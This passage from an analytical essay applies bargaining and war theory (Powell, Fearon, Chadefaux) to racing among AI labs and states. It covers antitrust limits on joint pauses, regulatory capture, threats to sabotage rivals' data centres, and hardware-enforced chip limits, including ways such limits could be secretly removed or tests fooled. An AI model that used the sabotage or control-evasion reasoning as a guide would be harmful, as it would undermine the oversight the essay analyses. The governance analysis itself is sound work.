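| Anthropic Institute's statement, June | A verified slowdown by other frontier developers | No one yet | Its reputation, and the others' restraint | Only if it feared the danger more than it valued its lead |
| Replies to Amodei, September | Nothing specified | Evaluators, where a company admits them | Its reputation | Yes, while the terms stay vague |
| White House Accord, September | Training or deploying a frontier model | An internal team, an outside auditor and the company's own board | Its reputation | Yes, because it may go on at full speed |
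| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | Training a model that advances the frontier | Anthropic, and possibly its embedded evaluators | Its reputation | Less with each model that speeds up research |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | Starting, testing or using a frontier model | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Possibly its permission to train or release the model | Perhaps not, but it would have no choice |

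Only the proposed law could hold a company against its own interest. Anthropic called for more regulation as it scaled back its unilateral promise. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to be able to block the deployment of models that failed independent tests. By November he wanted testers to be able to block internal training too. Amodei attributes this to the growing danger. In any case, a company in a close race would rather have rules that also bind its rivals than a promise that binds only itself.

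### May competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

Without such a law, American companies would have to agree among themselves, and that may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds *per se*, without considering any justification. A deal to limit output is a classic example, and Felstead warns that a joint pause would look very much like one, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

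The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers pause similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to pause carries the most risk. In an intermediate version, each company signs separately with a common auditor, which runs the tests and calls the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal contract, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product.

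The law therefore discourages the features that help keep companies to an agreement. Commitments, notice of failed tests, verification and penalties all help a court establish that competitors made a deal. Payments would add to the legal risk, because a judge might see an ordinary cartel if Birch paid Alder to develop more slowly, as in the earlier examples.

Arguing that the pause made people safer might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead allows that a court might treat AI more leniently, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But to find out, a company would have to risk years of litigation and damages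 of three times the plaintiff's loss.

Altman was right that OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption before improving its own safety, since a company acting alone makes no agreement with its rivals. An exemption would matter at the next stage, when companies promise each other specific limits. The antitrust agencies could issue guidance on when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. That would reassure the companies' lawyers somewhat, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress could give firmer protection with a statutory exemption. Courts might then enforce some of the agreement's terms, though not against a developer that refused to sign.

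Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring every developer to stop when its models cross specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The law would bind every developer in the United States, but none in China. In June, he saw no sign that Congress would pass one soon.

### Does pacing protect the companies that propose it?

Sacks suspected that the September proposals were a way of using regulation to keep competitors out. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, writing that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". His approach would leave the companies to set their own pace. Karpf thinks that competition for customers and investors does make AI more dangerous, but he doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

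Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence against Sacks's criticism, since it slowed no one else. The November proposal also fits poorly with a plan to shelter incumbents. Its rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small developers would avoid the cost. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he wants people to be able to sue companies for the harm they cause even if the companies comply with the rules. An industry seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

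The risk is greater for a strong challenger than for a small start-up. Suppose a third laboratory, Cedar, is six months behind Alder and Birch and improving faster than either. A rule that blocks more capable models until safety catches up would stop Cedar from overtaking Alder and Birch, which would keep their customers in the meantime. If Cedar could meet the same safety standard, it should be able to train the same model, but it may lack the staff to prove its case to the evaluators. If Alder and Birch wrote the tests themselves, they would have a strong incentive to make that proof difficult.

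That is a strong argument for having a public agency set the tests and hear appeals, and for limiting any antitrust exemption to named dangerous capabilities. Companies would still have to compete on price and on every product the safety rules allow. If prices rose as soon as pacing began, regulators could investigate whether the companies had agreed on more than safety.

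## When can no agreement hold, and what do rivals do then?

In most of the breakdowns so far, the party that grew left the agreement, but the other party may act first. If Birch expects Alder to dictate terms in a few years, it may prefer a confrontation now, while it still has a good chance of winning, even though both would do better under an agreement.

### When the declining side can't afford to wait

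*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell, 2004) derives a condition under which no agreement can hold. Suppose that Alder and Birch divide a benefit of 1 each period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the benefit over all periods is worth 10. Either can force a showdown at any time, by starting an all-out race or attacking the other's computers, for example. The showdown destroys 20% of the benefit, and the winner takes the rest from then on, which is worth 8. Birch has a 70% chance of winning today, so acting now gives it an expected 0.7 × 8 = 5.6.

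Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what Alder and Birch can each secure by forcing a showdown at date *t*, and let W be the total value of 10. To avoid a showdown, Alder has to leave Birch at least M₂(t). It can give Birch this period's whole benefit of 1. From the next period on, it can't credibly leave Birch more than W − M₁(t+1), because Alder would rather force a showdown than accept less than M₁(t+1). Bargaining therefore fails if

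M₂(t) > 1 + δ[W − M₁(t+1)].

| Birch's chance of winning next period | What Birch can secure now | The most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.68 |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 4.96 |

The breaking point is a fall to about 0.39.

This agreement would pass the joint test, since at each date the two can secure only 8 of the 10 between them. But the joint test assumes that parties can transfer benefits freely, and here Alder can't. Birch wants compensation before Alder becomes strong, and if Birch's chance is about to fall to 0.3, even the whole of this period's benefit leaves Birch 0.64 short. Alder could close the gap by borrowing 0.64 from an outsider who was sure to collect later. A growing company with rich investors may therefore have more room to bargain than the states in Powell's examples.

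Rearranging the condition gives

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > W − M₁(t) − M₂(t).

The left side of the condition is the growth in what Alder can secure, and the right side is what a showdown would waste. If Birch's chance falls to 0.3, the growth is 2.64 and the waste is 2, so the condition holds. If it falls only to 0.5, the growth is 1.2 and the condition fails. When nobody's strength changes, the left side is negative and the condition never holds. Powell points out that this is why patient players can always cooperate in games that repeat unchanged.

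Powell doubted that ordinary economic growth shifts military power fast enough to meet the condition, though he admitted that realistic numbers for such simple models are hard to find. AI could shift power faster if better AI systems speed up the research behind their successors.

Colin Krainin later showed that a slow shift can also cause war if it persists. Suppose Alder and Birch count in months and weight each month at 0.99 of the one before, which is about 0.89 a year. A benefit of 1 a month is then worth 100, and a showdown reduces that to 80. Birch's chance of winning falls by two percentage points a month for 20 months, from 0.7 to 0.3. No single month's change comes close to meeting Powell's condition. But in month 20 Alder will be able to secure 56, which is worth 45.8 today, so Birch can expect at most 54.2 from waiting, compared with the 56 it can secure by forcing a showdown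 now. Waiting would be at least as good only if the same fall took two years or longer.

The showdown needn't be violent. Powell discusses de Figueiredo's work on political parties that expect to lose office. Such a party may lock its policy into rigid procedures, even though it would prefer a flexible policy if it could trust its successor. In American states, fiscal conservatives in a weak position were more likely than those in a strong one to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items of spending. A government that feared AI and expected to lose the next election might likewise pass a safety law that would be hard to update.

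### First strikes and long wars

Two years later, Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that an advantage in striking first can prevent agreement, just as growth in a party's power can. A party that negotiates instead of striking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which immediately shifts power to the rival. If conflict destroys 20% of the benefits and both sides are patient, bargaining fails when striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Two equally capable laboratories could be in this position if a surprise breakout usually succeeded.

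Conflict can also result when staying on guard uses up too much of the benefit. In the example, a showdown wastes a fifth of it. If Alder and Birch together had to use more than a fifth to watch and deter each other forever, and the winner of a showdown could stop doing so, a showdown would leave more to divide than peace would.

In these cases both sides know everything relevant, so better information wouldn't help them. It might even end the talks sooner. Powell gives the example of Britain before the Second World War. Britain made larger and larger concessions while unsure of Hitler's aims, and became more willing to fight as it became surer of them.

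Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that this theory explains how wars begin but not how they end. If Alder can't make a credible promise before the fighting, it is unclear why it could make one afterwards, unless one side has destroyed the other. Yet 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total victory.

In one model, war is a series of costly battles, and the sides can negotiate between them. A large, rapid shift in power is then not enough to cause war. Peace fails because both sides want it so much that each expects the other to settle soon after a surprise attack, so the threat of a long war doesn't deter one. As the fighting uses up resources, there is less to gain from continuing, and threats that were not credible at the start can become credible. The sides may then make peace on terms that leave both worse off than if either had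 conceded the prize at the start. Rivals in an AI race might resume negotiating in the same way, but a catastrophe would end the process before they could.

### Concessions that strengthen the next demand

An agreement can avoid conflict and still ruin one of the parties. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) studied states that bargain over territory, where any gain makes a state stronger in later bargaining. He found that a state will give way rather than fight, even when one concession will lead to many more, as long as a small concession shifts power only slightly. Its rival demands just enough each time to leave it indifferent between accepting and fighting.

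Suppose that each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, that the discount factor is 0.9, and that war would harm the state facing the demands as much as losing the whole territory for two periods. The other state then takes another 2% of the territory each period. Starting from an even split, it owns all the territory after 25 periods, without a war.

Whether the demands ever stop depends on how much power each gain brings. If extra territory adds little to a state's chance of winning, the two states settle on a stable division from almost any starting point. If it adds a lot, the state that starts ahead ends up with nearly everything. Chips and permission to automate research probably add a lot, because both speed up the work that produces the next advantage. Birch could therefore lose its whole position by granting Alder a series of small exceptions, even if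 accepting each one was better than letting the agreement break down.

War becomes possible again if a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, shifts power abruptly. In Fearon's model, even a small jump in power can cause war between patient states. Powell traces this to an assumption that patient players lose almost nothing by fighting. If war instead destroys 20% of the benefits, only a jump of at least 25 percentage points makes fighting certain. Handing over a frontier model's weights could conceivably shift power that much, though an extra shipment of chips probably wouldn't.

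### Could the growing party give up some of its growth?

If Birch fears how powerful Alder will become, Alder can offer to limit its own power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, argues that most models of war leave out this option because they treat each side's future power as fixed. In his two-period model, the sides divide military resources as well as territory. As long as they can divide the resources as finely as they like, they never fight, however large or fast the expected shift in power.

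In the first example, Alder's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.3 to 0.7. If Alder disposed of enough chips to keep that chance from rising above 0.61, Birch could accept waiting instead of forcing a showdown. Alder's prospects would then be worth 4.4, compared with 2.4 in a showdown, so Alder would be better off despite giving up the chips.

States have made such sacrifices. In the 18th century, the French minister Choiseul limited the navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States, whose fleet was growing fast, scrapped 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones. When Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria after 1769, Russia and its neighbours restored the balance of power by dividing parts of Poland among themselves. That kept the peace between the great powers but harmed a country too weak to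 refuse, and two AI powers could make a similar bargain that harms everyone else.

Chadefaux thinks states limit their own growth more often than it appears, because a state that foresees trouble may do so quietly. He suggests that this is why states rarely start wars to forestall an attack. But such wars would also be rare if power seldom shifted enough to matter, so their rarity isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

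Chadefaux also describes several conditions under which a growing party can't bargain its power away. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, don't come in small amounts. The rising side may then have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that it puts itself in danger. Knowledge and training are also hard to hand over. Chadefaux doesn't consider this a serious problem for armies, since skill is of little use without weapons and territory. It is more serious for AI, because a laboratory that has found a much more efficient training method can't forget it, and the method makes any chips the laboratory keeps more dangerous.

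A party may also refuse because the source of its power is valuable in itself. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. He shows that war can occur when the same asset brings both income and power and the two sides differ in patience. The most dangerous combination is an impatient rising side, which won't make large concessions now for a better future, and a patient declining side, which won't accept a bad future.

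Third parties make concessions more damaging to whoever makes them. If Alder gives up chips to reassure Birch, it also becomes weaker against Cedar. In Chadefaux's model with three states, the middle state may fight a declining neighbour because appeasing it would mean losing too much in the next negotiation with the other neighbour.

Leaders may be unable to win support at home for a concession, or to commit their successors to it. Many in Japan's army and on the political right considered it treason when the prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed the London naval agreement in 1930, and an assassin attacked him that year. A company's board can replace a cautious chief executive, and the next one may not feel bound by a promise to stay small.

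### What is left when ordinary bargaining fails

Rivals still have several options. Each changes the participation or compliance constraint differently, and most depend on a further promise.

| Course | What it does to the constraints | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Gives each party its outside option | Nothing, until someone wants to stop |
| Threat of sabotage | Makes a breakout worth less, but may make acting early worth more | Each side striking only when it said it would |
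| Shorter or narrower agreement | Covers fewer dates or smaller temptations | A new bargain when it ends |
| Limit on growth | Holds down later outside options | Nobody rebuilding what they gave up |
| Limits built into chips | Removes most ways of leaving quickly | The people who can change the limits |
| Joint ownership | Leaves no rival to overtake | Partners not founding new rivals |
| Government enforcement | Adds a penalty for leaving | Later governments still applying it |

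Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a simple model of when racing looks attractive. Two blocs each get 1 from cooperating. Winning a race safely is worth 1.5, while losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If racing carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, the expected value of breaking the agreement first is 1.5 × 0.9 times the bloc's chance of winning. Racing is then worthwhile only if that chance is above 74%. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. If winning is worth 1.5 but the chance of catastrophe is above one third, cooperating is better even for a bloc that is certain to win the race.

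These figures may somewhat understate how tempting it is to race, because a government would probably rather lose to foreigners than to a machine. They also show that the decision to race depends heavily on what each side thinks victory is worth. A company or government that expects victory to be worth ten times what it has now will race unless it has almost no chance of winning.

### The threat of sabotage

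Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that great powers could deter each other from racing by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. They called this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert hacking to attacks on data centres.

The threat of sabotage can preserve an agreement that would otherwise fail. In an earlier example, complying was worth 70 to Alder and a breakout was worth 85. Suppose successful sabotage would leave Alder with only 40. If Birch had at least a one in three chance of success, the breakout would be worth no more than 70 on average, and Alder would have no reason to try it.

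But the same capability gives Birch a better way to strike early. Suppose precise sabotage makes a showdown less destructive, so that it wastes only 10% of the benefit. In Powell's example, Birch can then secure 6.3 now. If its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.5, it can get at most 5.95 by waiting, so it strikes. If a showdown wasted 20%, Birch would wait. Sabotage that wastes little enough to be a believable threat may therefore also waste little enough to be worth using against a rival that has kept its word.

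Each side would have to know which activities the other would treat as a bid for dominance, and detect any such bid in time to act. A better algorithm is harder to find and attack than a large data centre. The growing side can also bury or disperse its computers, so the threat of attack may weaken just as that side becomes more tempted to break out. And a nuclear power whose data centre has just been attacked may retaliate without considering whether the attack was only a warning.

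Aarne and Petrie suggest a gentler version, similar to the shared keys discussed earlier, in which much of each bloc's AI computing needs an operating licence from the others. A lagging state could negotiate for shared technology or a slower pace by threatening to withhold its licence, which would stop the chips without bombing them. However, the scheme depends on special hardware, and a state that had secretly removed the licence requirement from its own chips could turn off everyone else's.

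### Asking for less, or growing less

A short agreement can end before any party becomes strong enough to want to leave. But if the parties know when it will end, they may break it early because each expects the others to break it on the last day. Short agreements therefore work best for exchanges that benefit both sides immediately, such as rivals swapping warnings about a security flaw on the same day. These exchanges are useful, but they don't stop the rivals from racing.

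A narrower agreement leaves most of the competition unrestricted. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a promise to preserve the whole balance of power from a promise not to threaten other states' sovereignty. Under the second, a leading state could keep developing AI but would not, for example, build missile defences that made its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. The leader gives up much less than under the first, so it is more likely to sign.

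The lagging state has good reason to hesitate, because by the time someone invents a threatening technology that the agreement doesn't mention, it could be far behind in everything else. It may do better to press for a broader agreement while it still has military and economic strength to bargain with. Under Powell's condition, that is also when ignoring the lagging state is most dangerous.

Limiting the growth of capabilities deals with the cause more directly. States could cap the computing used for training, the total computing in data centres, or the measured abilities of models. Aarne and Petrie note that a cap on total data-centre computing would need only effective tracking of the chip supply, while a cap on abilities would need tests that a developer couldn't fool. If states capped only chips, a state with more computing could still widen its lead by devoting more of it to AI systems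 that search for better algorithms.

A limit on growth is easier to trust than a promise to share future gains, because a party that has never built a factory needs time to build one. The limit protects the other party only for as long as building would take. If Alder could make up its missing chips within a single period, stopping at 0.61 would not reassure Birch.

### Limits built into the chips

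A party can't abandon a rule that its own computers enforce. Aarne and Petrie, writing for ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI, describe adding a secure processor to AI chips inside a tamper-proof enclosure. In one version, the processor only reports whether a computation complies with the agreed rules. In another, it blocks forbidden computations, such as a training run above a set size that hasn't passed certain safety checks. The chip accepts new rules only if all the parties, or a large majority, have signed them cryptographically.

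If the chips themselves enforce the rules, a state can't abandon those rules overnight. A state that makes its own chips could still leave gradually by producing unprotected ones, but the others would have time to react. States might deliberately spread out the supply chain so that no bloc could make advanced chips alone. As of 2025, no state had a complete supply chain for them.

Rivals would first have to trust the device. They could design it together, or use two processors, one from each bloc, that lock the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors would oversee the factories and closely examine a random sample of finished chips. If they sampled one chip in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised chip if there were 1,000 of them, and a 99% chance if there were 5,000. Someone would also have to account for all the powerful chips made before the system began.

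A hidden flaw would do more damage under enforcement, where the chips themselves obey the rules, than under verification, where inspectors only watch. A state that discovers cheating under verification can respond with its own unrestricted chips, but under enforcement its chips remain restricted while the cheat runs ahead. Using the figures from Aarne and Petrie's race model, suppose that an early lead gives the cheat a 55% chance of winning under verification and an 85% chance under enforcement. Breaking the rules is then worth 0.74 under verification and 1.15 under enforcement, compared with 1 for complying. However, if verification collapses, everyone can turn a large stock of chips to forbidden work at once.

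Rules in hardware also have to change as AI does. If every state must sign an update, any of them can block it. Outdated rules then stay in force unless they expire without a new signature, in which case a state can threaten the whole industry by refusing to sign. With majority voting among three blocs, two could combine against the third. Chips also can't always detect what they are being used for. Aarne and Petrie doubt, for instance, that a chip controlling a drone could detect whether the cargo was a package or a bomb.

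So the hardware reduces what the parties have to promise each other, though they must still agree on who may change the rules. That is real progress if the rules seldom need changing, but rules for AI would probably need changing often.

### One owner, or an authority above the rivals

Joint ownership can save an agreement that fails only because of the temptation to break out. In the breakout example, cooperation was worth 100 to the two laboratories together and a race was worth 80, but no division of the 100 could keep both in the agreement. If they merged, Alder's owners could take 70% of the shares and Birch's 30%. Both would do better than in a race, and Alder would have no separate rival to overtake. Courts routinely enforce shareholders' rights, but they can't do the same for a vague promise to develop slowly.

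The merger has to happen before Alder becomes strong enough to refuse it. If the talks collapse after the two have compared their methods, whichever learned more keeps the advantage. Competition authorities may object to a merger of two leading developers, with some reason, since customers would have fewer choices and the public would have to rely on a single set of managers. Researchers who dislike the result can leave and start a new company, as Anthropic's founders did after OpenAI, and Cedar can also keep racing.

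States can't merge so easily, but they can pool particular industries. In 1951 France, West Germany and four neighbours put their coal and steel under a common High Authority. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had said the aim was to make war "not only unthinkable but materially impossible". Chadefaux regards this as a bargain over the sources of power. Unlike the Treaty of Versailles, it let the German economy grow, and it also ensured that France would notice early if German industry turned towards war.

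The High Authority could impose fines but could not force a state to pay them. The arrangement also offered its members trade, and Western Europe had other reasons for peace, so how much the pooling of coal and steel contributed to peace is hard to say. Aarne and Petrie list a shared international AI project among the ways to preserve a balance of power, and call it a significant political ask. Its members would have to agree on who directs the research and who may use the results, and verify that none of them was running a second project at home.

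When the rivals are companies, a government can use penalties to make breaking an agreement less attractive. Alder gains 15 by breaking out instead of complying. If a regulator has a 30% chance of catching it in time, a penalty of 50 cancels that gain on average. The regulator could also take away Alder's permission to train models, which works better than a fine against a company that expects to become enormously rich.

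A penalty written today must still apply when Alder is much stronger, but a later legislature can usually repeal it. The government must also be willing to enforce it. If its army and tax office depend on Alder's models by then, shutting Alder down could hurt the government more than it hurts Alder. The government should therefore set the penalty and arrange a second supplier while Alder is still one developer among several.
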